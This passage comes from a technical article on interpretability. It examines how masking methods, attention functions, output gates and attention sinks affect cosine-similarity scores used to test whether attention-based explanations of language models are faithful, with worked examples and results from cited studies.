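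Part of this gap may reflect a strength of RoBERTa. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic, so a good classifier's prediction should often stay the same. Crothers and colleagues accept masking scores for comparing explanations of one model but advise against using them to compare different models. The same advice should apply to attention-output similarity, since the two models' internal vectors also moved by different amounts.

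The choice of mask can reverse the result of a faithfulness test, even within one model. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations of seven language models on four tasks. They kept the top fifth of the tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other texts, excluding words that strongly suggested an answer. They counted how often the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size, where chance would give 50%.

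For a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention-based explanations scored 86.4% with deletion but 42.6%, worse than chance, with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, they scored almost the same with both masks, at 77.3% and 77.5%. Changing the mask moved five of the 28 combinations of model and task across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

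No simple correction would fix this, because the direction of the error varies. Deletion usually gave higher scores than replacement on short texts, but for most models it gave lower scores on long film reviews. On those reviews, the same Llama model scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves too little normal text for the model to handle.

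Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, found a similar problem in images, sound recordings and brain signals. They compared three masks, which set the chosen features to zero, estimate them from their neighbours, or replace them with values altered to increase the model's error. Which explanation method scored best often depended on the mask. The same method scored best under zeroing and estimation in four of six kinds of data, but the best method under the error-increasing mask never matched the best under either of the others. Zeros can look unnatural, and values estimated from neighbours can preserve the information the mask was meant to hide.

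Hsieh and colleagues argue that their error-increasing mask is less biased, partly because of its results on random rankings. Masking the top-ranked features of a random ranking should do the same damage as masking the bottom-ranked ones, and the two results were generally closer with their mask. This is weak evidence because the top and bottom tenths of a random ranking are both random samples of the features, so the results should match on average for any mask, however unnatural. A remaining gap mainly suggests that the test used too few random rankings. Their finding that the best-scoring explanation method changes with the mask does not depend on this argument.

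None of these experiments scored an explanation by the cosine similarity of attention outputs. But distribution shift affects a model's internal vectors as well as its final answer, so measuring at the attention output does not avoid it.

### Training the model on masks

If unfamiliar masks cause the trouble, one solution is to train the model on masked text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* does this while fine-tuning RoBERTa for a particular task. The method leaves half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, it draws a masking rate uniformly between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the tokens at random. Ordinary pretraining masks only about 12% to 15% of tokens, far fewer than many tests of explanations do.

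One simple test is to mask every token. This leaves the model only the length of the text, so it should do at least as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models trained with masks reached this level, but normally fine-tuned models did not. In a statistical comparison of internal vectors, masked texts also consistently appeared normal only for the models trained with masks, including when tokens were masked according to explanations. This comparison can detect a shift away from normal texts but cannot prove that there is none.

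The method needs only one training run, unlike retraining the model after each removal, and it did not reduce accuracy on unmasked text across 16 datasets. It took roughly twice as many passes through the training data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to train reliably on artificial reasoning tasks. It also relies on a mask token, which models like BERT already have but most text-generating models lack, and adding one is harder.

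Hase and colleagues had earlier trained models on masked inputs, which made the models more robust to hidden words. Accuracy on intact text fell by about 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but the apparent quality of explanations changed much more. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they hid the words ranked highest by LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to many masked copies of the text. This lowered the probability of BERT's original answer by 52 points after normal training, but by only 36 after training with masks. In the supplement, they warn against preferring the normally trained model for its higher explanation scores, because its reaction to unfamiliar inputs may account for the difference.

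Training on random masks does not fully match the test, because explanation methods do not select words at random. Hase and colleagues considered training on masks taken from real explanations, but estimated that this could require up to 1,000 times as many model runs.

A more basic objection to fine-tuning is that it produces a different model, and an explanation that is faithful to the new model may not be faithful to the old one. Basu and Chakraborty therefore prefer to leave a deployed model unchanged and test it with more than one mask. Their objection is weaker if developers train with masks from the start and deploy the resulting model.

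Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a masking test is valid only if the model's training included the altered states the mask creates, or explicitly prepared the model for them. Their eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, learns by reconstructing texts in which anything from none to all of the tokens are masked, so a mask token in its input is a familiar sign that information is missing.

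This condition rules out zeroed embeddings and mask tokens for most existing models that generate text. It also rules out blocking a key in a single layer, unless the model was trained with such blocks. This is a problem for attention-output similarity because almost no model was trained with the mask that best isolates one layer, and the masks that are used in training act on the input, so they change every layer.

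Meeting the condition is also not sufficient. Madsen and colleagues separately require an explanation's scores to predict the effect of applying the mask. In addition, a model that is good at filling in blanks may infer a hidden word from its neighbours. If it can predict "waste" from "a complete ___ of time", masking that word removes very little information, even if the model relied on it when it was visible.

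### Replacing words with fluent alternatives

Replacing masked words with fluent text makes it possible to test a model without retraining it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, trained a second language model as an editor. The editor receives a text with some words masked, along with a target answer, and fills the gaps so that the text suggests that answer. The procedure first masks and replaces the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest, then adds 10% at a time, up to half the text, until the model under test changes its answer. The test rates an explanation higher when the editor has to change fewer words.

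To check whether the edited texts looked normal, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how improbable the model under test found them. They flagged any text less probable than 99% of the original film reviews, so about 1% of unaltered reviews would be flagged. The table gives the flagged share for Gemma-2b-instruct, a small model with no fine-tuning for the task. Each column uses a different explanation method to choose the words. (KernelSHAP, like LIME, fits a simple model to many altered copies of the text.)

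| How the words were hidden | Gradient length | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent replacement (Pythia-1.4B as editor) | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Fluent replacement (GPT-J as editor) | 8.3% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Blocked attention | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Unknown-word token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Blocking attention leaves the text intact, but most of the results were still highly improbable under the model. Mask tokens did even worse, which is unsurprising because the model was not trained to use them. The choice of mask also affected the ranking of explanation methods. The best methods were largely the same across the editors but differed considerably across the other masks.

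For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on film reviews, almost no texts were flagged with any mask. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as a sign that fine-tuned models cope better with damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language needed to recognise unusual text, so the low figures may be partly due to the fine-tuned model having become poor at detecting it.

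The method can separate good explanations from bad ones. On film reviews, the editors had to change 32% to 36% of the words to reverse the fine-tuned model's answer when words were selected by gradient length, compared with 44% to 46% when they were selected at random. Integrated gradients did no better than random selection. But the procedure needs an additional language model, takes a lot of computation on long texts, and has been tried only on classification. The editor may also insert a word that triggers the other answer for reasons unrelated to the words it replaced.

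That last problem is worse for a cosine because the editor selects words that push the model towards a different answer, so the new attention output reflects that push as well as the missing word. It would be better to draw several natural replacements without aiming at any answer, and average the cosines. Each replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, to keep the positions aligned.

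### A rule for choosing, and a check

The mask should match the claim under test. Blocking a token's key in one layer, while keeping that layer's inputs fixed, tests whether the layer uses that token directly, and the result applies only to that layer. Hiding a word before the first layer tests whether the word mattered to the model. The word should be replaced with a mask token if the model was trained with one at similar masking rates, and otherwise with several fluent alternatives. In both tests, the mask should be the same for every explanation in the comparison.

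One way to check whether a mask has failed is to repeat the test with a different kind of mask, each time comparing the explanation with random token sets of the same size. If the explanation does better than the random sets with one mask and worse with the other, as Llama 3.2's explanations did, at least one mask is unsuitable and the cosine can't show whether the explanation is faithful. The second mask must be capable of giving a different result from the first. In a single softmax head, zeroing a token's value always gives the same cosine as blocking its key, so neither can check the other. Replacing the token's key and value with those of a word from another text can provide a check on blocking the key. Agreement between two masks is reassuring but not conclusive, since both may disturb the model in the same way.

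## How the attention function changes the score

In a single softmax head, blocking a token's key gives the same cosine as zeroing its value, but this isn't guaranteed for other kinds of attention. Some models use a different attention function (the rule that turns query-key scores into weights), and others adjust the output after computing it. The same mask can therefore produce very different cosines in two models, even if their scores and value vectors are identical.

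### Attention functions and output gates

Token $j$ has the score $s_j = q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, however low its score.

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed a more selective replacement. Sparsemax picks the set of non-negative weights that sum to one and lie closest to the scores. This amounts to subtracting a threshold $\tau$ from every score and replacing negative results with zero:

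$$a_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0), \quad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j a_j = 1$$

Sigmoid attention drops the requirement that the weights sum to one. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own token's score and a constant $b$, the bias:

$$a_j = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_j + b))}$$

In *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues recommend a bias of $-\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, so that the output does not grow with length. Their sigmoid models matched softmax models on language, images and speech, as long as the attention outputs were not too large early in training.

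ReLU attention sets each weight to $a_j = \max(s_j, 0)$. The weights have no upper limit, and if all the scores are negative, every weight is zero. Zhang, Titov and Sennrich (2021), in *Sparse Attention with Linear Units*, found that some heads in their translation models gave every token zero weight for many queries. The models failed to train with ReLU alone, so Zhang et al. also rescaled the combined output of the heads and, in one version, added a gate.

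A gate multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep softmax and apply the gate to its output:

$$\tilde{o} = o \odot \sigma(xW)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the attending position, $W$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A headwise gate uses one number for a head's whole output, while an elementwise gate uses a separate number for each entry. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next models use this kind of gating.

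### Blocking a key in one head

Suppose a mask blocks token $m$ in one head while the scores and values of the other tokens stay fixed. Under softmax, the ratio between any two remaining weights is $\exp(s_j - s_k)$, which doesn't depend on the blocked token. Those weights used to sum to $1 - a_m$ and must now sum to one, so each grows by the same factor:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1 - a_m}, \qquad o' = \frac{o - a_m v_m}{1 - a_m}$$

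The numerator is what remains of the output after subtracting the blocked token's contribution. Dividing by $1 - a_m$ lengthens this remainder without changing its direction, so it doesn't affect the cosine. The division doubles the remainder's length if the blocked token's weight is 0.5 and multiplies it by 100 if the weight is 0.99.

Sigmoid and ReLU attention leave the other weights alone, so

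$$o' = o - a_m v_m$$

In these models, blocking a key and zeroing its value give output vectors with the same length and direction. With sigmoid attention, this requires using the same bias in both runs. Code that recalculates the bias, $-\log n$, from the number of visible tokens will also change the remaining weights by different proportions.

Sparsemax behaves differently from the other functions. If the blocked token had a positive weight, the threshold $\tau$ falls until the remaining weights sum to one. Every remaining token that already had a positive weight gains the same amount, which changes the ratios between them. The threshold can also fall below the score of a token that previously had zero weight, so that token enters the output. In that case, the mask adds new information as well as removing the blocked token. If the blocked token had a weight of zero, the output doesn't change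 and the cosine is exactly 1.

With ReLU attention, a mask that blocks every token with a positive score makes the output a zero vector, even if other tokens are still visible. The cosine is then undefined, as it is when the output was already zero before masking. Leaving out these cases would hide the masks that had the greatest effect, so an evaluation should report the number of each.

### The same mask under four functions

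The table uses three tokens with scores 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 and value vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The first and third tokens move the output in opposite directions. The table shows the effect of masking the first token and, for comparison, the cosines for masking each of the others. The sigmoid row uses a bias of zero.

| Attention function | Original weights | Weights without the first token | Cosine, first token blocked | Cosine, second token blocked | Cosine, third token blocked |
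|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsemax | 0.70, 0.30, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Softmax | 0.48, 0.32, 0.20 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| ReLU | 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Sigmoid | 0.73, 0.65, 0.52 | 0.65, 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.86 |

With sparsemax, the original threshold is 0.3, so the third token has no weight and the output is (0.7, 0.3). Blocking the first token lowers the threshold to −0.15. The third token now gets a weight of 0.25, and the output becomes (−0.25, 0.75). Its cosine with the original is

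$$\frac{0.7 \times (-0.25) + 0.3 \times 0.75}{\sqrt{0.58}\,\sqrt{0.625}} \approx 0.08$$

Much of this change comes from the third token. Zeroing the first token's value instead would leave the weights at 0.7, 0.3 and 0, giving an output of (0, 0.3) and a cosine of 0.39. With sparsemax, key blocking and value zeroing can therefore give different scores even in one head, and the difference shows how much the tokens that gained weight affected the result.

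The gap between softmax and sigmoid has a different cause. Both functions leave the remaining weights in their original proportions, so their cosines differ only because the weights differed before the mask. Sigmoid with zero bias gives the three tokens fairly similar weights, while softmax concentrates weight on the first. A negative bias brings the sigmoid weights closer to the softmax weights. With $b = -\log 3$, the recommended value for three tokens, the sigmoid cosine is 0.44. As the bias falls further, sigmoid weights become proportional to $\exp(s_j)$ and the cosine approaches softmax's 0.30. For long texts, where $-\log n$ is strongly negative, a sigmoid head and a softmax head with the same ordinary scores would give almost the same cosine.

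The attention function can also change which token appears most important. Blocking the first token has the largest effect under sparsemax, softmax and ReLU, but blocking the second has a larger effect under sigmoid with zero bias. An explanation that ranks the first token highest would therefore do well in three of these heads and poorly in the fourth. The difference in results may be correct, because the four heads combine the tokens differently. Models trained with different attention functions would also learn different scores and values, so the example doesn't show which function usually gives lower cosines.

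### Whether sparse attention is easier to interpret

Sparsemax can give most tokens a weight of exactly zero, which seems to make explanations cleaner. Zhang and colleagues argue that a zero weight blocks all information from that token's vector within the attention layer, whereas a token with a small softmax weight can still matter if its value vector is long. This is correct for a single layer, but explanations are given in terms of input words, and a vector deep in the network can hold information from many words.

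In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparsity helps in practice. They trained BiLSTMs and transformers to classify film reviews and newsgroup posts, using softmax, sparsemax and a related function with adjustable sparsity. They compared the attention weights with two measures of each input word's importance, one based on gradients and one on removing the word. On IMDb film reviews, the correlation between attention weights and these measures fell as attention became sparser.

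They propose that a sparse model may spread information about a word across several internal vectors before attention selects among them. They measured this mixing with a score that is 0 for a vector that depends on one input word and 1 for a vector that depends equally on all of them. On IMDb, the BiLSTM averaged 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax, and the transformer averaged 0.76 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A model that attended to only a few vectors could therefore still rely on many words.

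Meister and colleagues also report a negative correlation between sparsity and how widely importance is spread over the input words, but they interpret it as showing that sparsity spreads importance more widely, when a negative correlation would mean the opposite. The falling correlation between attention and importance better supports their conclusion that there was no good reason to think sparse attention made models more interpretable. They also mention a contrary finding by Treviso and Martins (2020), that sparser attention scored better on a measure of how useful attention is as an explanation.

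A cosine of exactly 1 from a sparsemax head proves only that the head gave no weight to the vector at the blocked position. Information about the word at that position may still have reached the head through other vectors, because internal vectors mix information from several words.

### Adding up the heads

The cosine ignores softmax's rescaling only when it compares the outputs of a single head. A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and the blocked token usually has a different weight in each one. With $o_h$ for the output of head $h$, and value vectors that already include that head's block of the output matrix, the new layer output is

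$$o' = \sum_h \frac{o_h - a_m^{(h)} v_m^{(h)}}{1 - a_m^{(h)}}$$

When a token is blocked, each head divides its remaining attention weights by their sum. These weights grow most in heads that gave the blocked token a lot of weight, which turns the sum of the head outputs towards the outputs of those heads.

Suppose a token has a value vector of zero in both heads of a layer. The first head gives it a weight of 0.8 and outputs (0.2, 0), while the second gives it almost no weight and outputs (0, 1). The layer's output is (0.2, 1). Blocking the token leaves the second head's output as it was but lengthens the first head's to (1, 0), so the layer's output becomes (1, 1). The cosine between the outputs before and after blocking is 1 for each head but 0.83 for the layer. The whole-layer score therefore makes the token look important, even though it contributed nothing to the original output.

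Zeroing the token's values would leave the layer's output unchanged, and so would blocking the token in a sigmoid or ReLU model without further normalisation. Value zeroing is therefore the better mask for measuring how much a token contributed to a softmax layer's output. Key blocking instead tests how the layer would respond if the token were unavailable, including how its heads would redistribute their attention.

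Rescaling matters even more in the retention form. If the explanation contains only one token, every softmax head gives that token a weight of one and outputs its full value vector, even if the head originally gave it a weight of 0.001. A sigmoid head would still multiply the value vector by 0.001. Across a layer, softmax can therefore make a retained token contribute most through heads that originally gave it almost no weight.

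### Attention sinks

Attention sinks, usually the first token of a text, can make this rescaling extreme. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average attention to the first token was above 0.3. By this measure, 77% of heads in GPT2-XL and 99% in LLaMA3-8B had one. Most heads in the LLaMA model still had a sink when the text was random tokens, so these sinks did not depend on the text making sense.

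The usual explanation for attention sinks is that softmax weights must sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is useful. On this account, attending to a token with a short value vector changes the output little. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra key whose value was fixed at zero, so that attention to it added nothing to the output. In small models trained this way, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The models performed as well as those without the extra key.

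*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need a sink for some tasks. In the task it studies, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. To solve this almost perfectly, a single softmax layer must place nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. A model with several layers needs such a sink in at least one layer. ReLU attention can solve the task exactly without a sink, because its weights can all be zero.

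The proof also covers any attention function whose weights always sum to more than some positive minimum, and for which adding a token never increases the weights of the other tokens. Sparsemax meets both conditions, so sparse weights alone do not remove the need for a sink. The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo notes that some heads in real models work similarly. One head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

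Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of zero. The other tokens share the remaining 0.1, so the head's output is $0.1u$, where $u$ is the attention-weighted average of their value vectors. Blocking the sink under softmax changes the output to $u$, which points in the same direction. The cosine is therefore 1, and the single-head score does not reflect the tenfold increase in the output's length.

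This holds only if the sink's value vector is very short. If the vector is at right angles to $u$ and a hundredth as long, the cosine is 0.996. If it is a tenth as long, the cosine is only 0.74, because the sink's large weight makes its contribution almost as large as that of all the other tokens together.

Real sinks are not always negligible. Cunningham and Cirone found that in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token's value vector was short but tended to point away from the others, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the sink in this example had that angle and a tenth of $u$'s length, blocking it would give a cosine of 0.68. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vectors towards zero, the model's predictions steadily worsened. They conclude that sinks cancel part of what the other tokens add, instead of merely absorbing spare attention.

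Blocking a sink can have a large effect on a whole layer's output even if the sink's value vector is zero. In the earlier two-head example, raising the sink's attention weight from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the layer's cosine from 0.83 to 0.77. An explanation that only names the first token could therefore score very well in the deletion form on whole-layer outputs but very badly on an average of single-head cosines.

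The retention form has the opposite problem. An explanation made of meaningful words usually omits the first token, so the mask hides the sink and activates heads that had been nearly inactive. The whole-layer cosine may then fall even if the explanation includes every word the layer relied on. It is safer to leave sinks visible in every mask, including the random ones, and to test them separately if their role is of interest.

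Sinks are not always the first token, and punctuation marks can act as sinks too. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends looking for tokens with a high attention weight and a short value vector. This identifies candidates but does not prove that they are safe to ignore, because Cunningham and Cirone found that a short vector can still matter.

### Sinks in models with sigmoid attention or gates

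Sinks mostly disappear when the attention weights don't have to sum to one. Gu and colleagues trained language models of about 60 million parameters with different attention functions. The share of heads with a sink was 18.2% with softmax and 0.4% with sigmoid. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so that they summed to one, the share rose to 30.2%. This is good evidence that normalisation causes the sinks, since both versions used the same sigmoid function. In models with a billion parameters, the share was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with sigmoid, and the sigmoid model's predictions were only slightly worse.

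Gates can have a similar effect while keeping softmax. In Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter models, the first token received 46.7% of all attention without a gate, 4.8% with an elementwise gate and 7.3% with a headwise gate. Not every gate worked as well:

| Model | Share of attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% |
| Elementwise gate on the attention output | 4.8% |
| Headwise gate on the attention output | 7.3% |
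| Elementwise gate shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% |
| Gate that does not depend on the input | 36.4% |
| Gate that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The successful gates can switch each head off depending on the position that is attending. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found the same pattern when they trained seven-billion-parameter models. Without a gate, 46.0% of heads had a sink. Gates that depended on the current vector reduced that share to 4.5% when each entry had its own gate and 6.4% when each head did. Gates with fixed values left the share above 41%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models use sinks as a substitute for a gate.

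They also removed most sinks without a gate. When they trained only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%, and the model's predictions were as good as before. This doesn't contradict Ran-Milo's proof, which requires a sink only for certain tasks and, in a deep model, only in one layer. But knowing that a model uses softmax is not enough to know how common its sinks are.

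Some recent models add a learned constant to the softmax denominator, which acts as a sink without a token or a value vector. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying all the ordinary softmax weights in a head by one number:

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j\, g, \qquad g = \frac{\sum_n \exp(s_n)}{\sum_n \exp(s_n) + \exp(c)}$$

where $c$ is the learned constant. The ratios between the weights are the same as in softmax, so the cosine for a single head is too. In a whole layer, however, this constant limits the rescaling. If it takes up 0.9 of the attention, the real tokens share only 0.1, and blocking some of them can lengthen the rest by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This protection is incomplete if an ordinary sink remains. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can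 still receive a lot of attention despite such a constant.

The constant also affects the output differently from Qiu and colleagues' gates when a mask blocks a token. The number $g$ changes with the mask because it depends on the scores of all visible tokens, whereas the output gate depends only on the vector at the attending position, which stays fixed when the mask acts in one layer. A headwise gate therefore multiplies a head's output by the same number with and without the mask. This doesn't change that head's cosine, but the gate does change how much each head contributes to the layer's output.

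An elementwise gate can change the cosine even in a single head. In the earlier example with the simple classifier, deleting the decisive token changed the output from (10, 0.6) to (10, 0), with a cosine of 0.998. If a gate multiplies the first coordinate by 0.02 and the second by 1, the outputs become (0.2, 0.6) and (0.2, 0), and their cosine is 0.32. The mask and the explanation are the same, but the cosine is lower because the gate shrinks the large coordinate that the two outputs share.

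Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, found that a real gate also acts unevenly. They put every entry on the same scale, then compared outputs before and after the gate in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The patterns across positions most closely linked to sinks kept 74% of their strength, while those least linked kept 95%. When Kim and colleagues replaced each elementwise gate with its average, the figures were 96% and 99%, so most of the difference came from gating each entry separately. They did not measure the cosine at individual positions, but their result is a good reason to expect it to differ before and after the gate.

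For a gated model, the score should use the output after the gate, because the layer then adds that output to the residual stream. There is another reason to do this for the gated version of Zhang and colleagues' ReLU attention. It computes the gate from the attention output, so a mask can change both the gate and the vector it multiplies.

### Comparisons between models

If two models use different attention functions, a lower deletion cosine in one doesn't show that its explanations are more faithful. Subtracting the average for random masks doesn't solve this. In the three-token example, an explanation naming the first token beats the average over all single-token masks by 0.35 under softmax but by 0.02 under sigmoid with zero bias, even though the attention scores and values are identical.

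Comparing two softmax models, even two versions of the same model, is also unsafe if their sinks differ, especially when the test uses whole-layer outputs and blocks keys. When Sun and colleagues doubled the amount of training text, the share of heads with a sink rose from 46.0% to 63.3%. Excluding sinks from the masks helps but does not remove the difference. In a head whose sink has a weight of 0.9, blocking half of the other attention increases the remaining weights by about 5%. In a head without a sink, blocking half of the attention doubles them. The second head's contribution to the layer therefore changes much more, regardless of how good the explanation is.

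Value zeroing avoids this rescaling, but the sinks still affect how much each head contributes before the mask. Comparing a gated model with an ungated one has the same problem, which is worse if one score uses the output before the gate and the other uses the output after it. Models with sparsemax or ReLU produce cosines of exactly 1 whenever a mask hides only tokens with zero weight, which raises their average scores without measuring the explanation's faithfulness.

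The score is much safer for comparing explanations of one model, using the same layer, mask and measuring point throughout. Researchers can then check whether the same explanation method ranks first in several models, without comparing the sizes of the cosines. But a method might consistently rank first because of how it treats attention sinks. Repeating the comparison with the sinks always visible would test this.

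## What the cosine leaves out

Testing explanations of one model, with the same layer and mask throughout, avoids the problems of comparing models. But the cosine still measures only the angle between two attention outputs, and a token can supply most of an output without affecting that angle.

### The cosine after deleting a token

Each token adds the vector $a_j v_j$ to the attention output $o$. Two numbers describe this vector relative to the output. One is its relative length,

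$$r_j = \frac{\|a_j v_j\|}{\|o\|}$$

and the other is its contribution weight, which Cunningham and Cirone define as

$$c_j = \frac{o \cdot a_j v_j}{\|o\|^2}$$

The contribution weight is the token's share of the output, measured along the output's direction. The shares add up to one because the vectors $a_j v_j$ add up to $o$. A share is negative if the token's vector is more than 90° from the output. The share equals $r_j$ if the two vectors point in the same direction, and is smaller than $r_j$ otherwise.

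Setting the token's value to zero leaves $o' = o - a_j v_j$. Dropping the subscripts, the dot product of the two outputs is $\|o\|^2(1-c)$, and the squared length of the new one is $\|o\|^2(1-2c+r^2)$. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

$$\cos(o, o') = \frac{1-c}{\sqrt{1-2c+r^2}}$$

The formula also works for a set of tokens, with $c$ and $r$ computed from the sum of their vectors. In a single softmax head, it holds whether the mask zeroes values or blocks keys, because the resulting outputs $o'$ differ only in length. For a whole softmax layer, it holds only if the mask zeroes values.

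A token with $c = r = 0.9$ supplies 90% of the output, all of it along the output's direction, but deleting it gives a cosine of $0.1/\sqrt{0.01} = 1$. The table compares this token with three others.

| Deleted token | $c$ | $r$ | Cosine | New length ÷ old length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies 90% of the output | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Supplies 110%, partly cancelled by other tokens | 1.1 | 1.1 | −1 | 0.1 |
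| Pulls directly against the output | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| At right angles to the output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.894 | 1.118 |

The first two deletions leave nearly the same small remnant of the original vector, but their cosines are at opposite ends of the scale. The last token contributes nothing along the output's direction, yet deleting it lowers the cosine more than deleting the token that contributes 90%.

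The expression under the square root equals $(1-c)^2 + (r^2-c^2)$, which explains these results. The term $r^2-c^2$ is the squared length of the token's component perpendicular to the output. If this component is zero, deleting the token can shrink, stretch or reverse the output but cannot otherwise change its direction. A small perpendicular component also has little effect. If $c$ is 0 and the perpendicular component is a tenth as long as the output, the cosine is still 0.995.

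The retention form has the same gap. Keeping only one token gives a cosine of $c/r$, which is 1 for the token that supplies 90% of the output. A token with $c = r = 0.1$ also scores 1 in both forms, so neither form distinguishes the two tokens.

Exact alignment is an extreme case. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Cirone found that the cosine between a token's value vector and the output averaged about 0.012, although individual cosines varied widely. Even a dominant token's value vector usually has a component perpendicular to the output. Suppose one token has 0.9 of a head's attention, and the rest goes to a value vector of the same length whose cosine with the first is 0.2. Deleting the dominant token then lowers the cosine between the original and masked outputs from 1 to 0.30. The problem is more serious for large sets of tokens, because their perpendicular components tend to cancel.

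### Evidence from erasing tokens

A contribution weight is the product of three factors:

$$c_j = a_j \times \frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|} \times \cos(o, v_j)$$

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether each factor helps identify important tokens. They ranked tokens by attention weight alone, by attention weight times the length of the value vector, by that product divided by the output's length, and by the absolute size of the contribution weight. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

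The experiment set the value vectors of a chosen share of tokens to zero in every layer. It went through the layers in order, so each layer received inputs that the earlier erasures had already changed. It then measured the change in perplexity, a score that is higher when a model predicts text less well. The experiment was run once on the top-ranked tokens and once on the bottom-ranked ones.

On GSM8K, contribution weights did best on both tests, in all four models and at every removal rate. The overall order was the same on FineWeb-Edu, with a partial deviation in DeepSeek-7B. Adding the direction of the value vectors improved the rankings more than adding their length. In Llama 3.1 8B, erasing the tokens with the lowest contribution weights also preserved question-answering accuracy at higher removal rates than erasing the tokens ranked lowest by the other methods.

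The advantage was less consistent when Cunningham and Cirone ranked tokens across all layers instead of within each layer, especially in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They also published the perplexity results as curves without a table of values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

A token's share of the attention can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. In the Llama model, the first token received 71% of the attention but supplied only 14% of the output. Among the other tokens, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variation in contribution weights, while attention multiplied by alignment explained 83%.

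These experiments ranked tokens and did not test the cosine between masked and unmasked outputs, but they still give reason for concern. A contribution weight measures the part of a token's vector that lies along the output, while the cosine falls only because of the part perpendicular to it. The ranking that best predicted damage to the model therefore used information that the cosine mostly discards. Cunningham and Cirone did not rank tokens by their perpendicular parts, so their results don't show how much worse such a ranking would be.

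### Directions that many outputs share

Two attention outputs can have a high cosine even if their inputs have little in common. This would almost never happen with random vectors, because the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that vectors inside transformers have average cosines far above those expected for random vectors. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

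Busigin and Pinter (2026) measured the effect in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, which studies how Llama2-7B puts together words that are split in two, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". In the second of the model's 32 layers, they compared attention outputs at the second piece for 6,254 pairs of words with the same first piece, and then for words with different first pieces.

| Attention output compared | Same first piece | Different first piece |
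|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 0.948 | 0.739 |
| Head 24 | 0.923 | 0.214 |
| Head 27 | 0.998 | 0.144 |
| Head 28 | 0.834 | 0.231 |

This layer gives a whole-layer cosine of 0.739 even for words with different beginnings. The single heads separate the two cases much better, but Busigin and Pinter reported these three because they carry most of the information about the first piece, so other heads may have much higher baselines. The inputs were also very short, each with the same start marker followed by only two other tokens. The marker can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same every time. In such short inputs, it could account for much of the shared direction.

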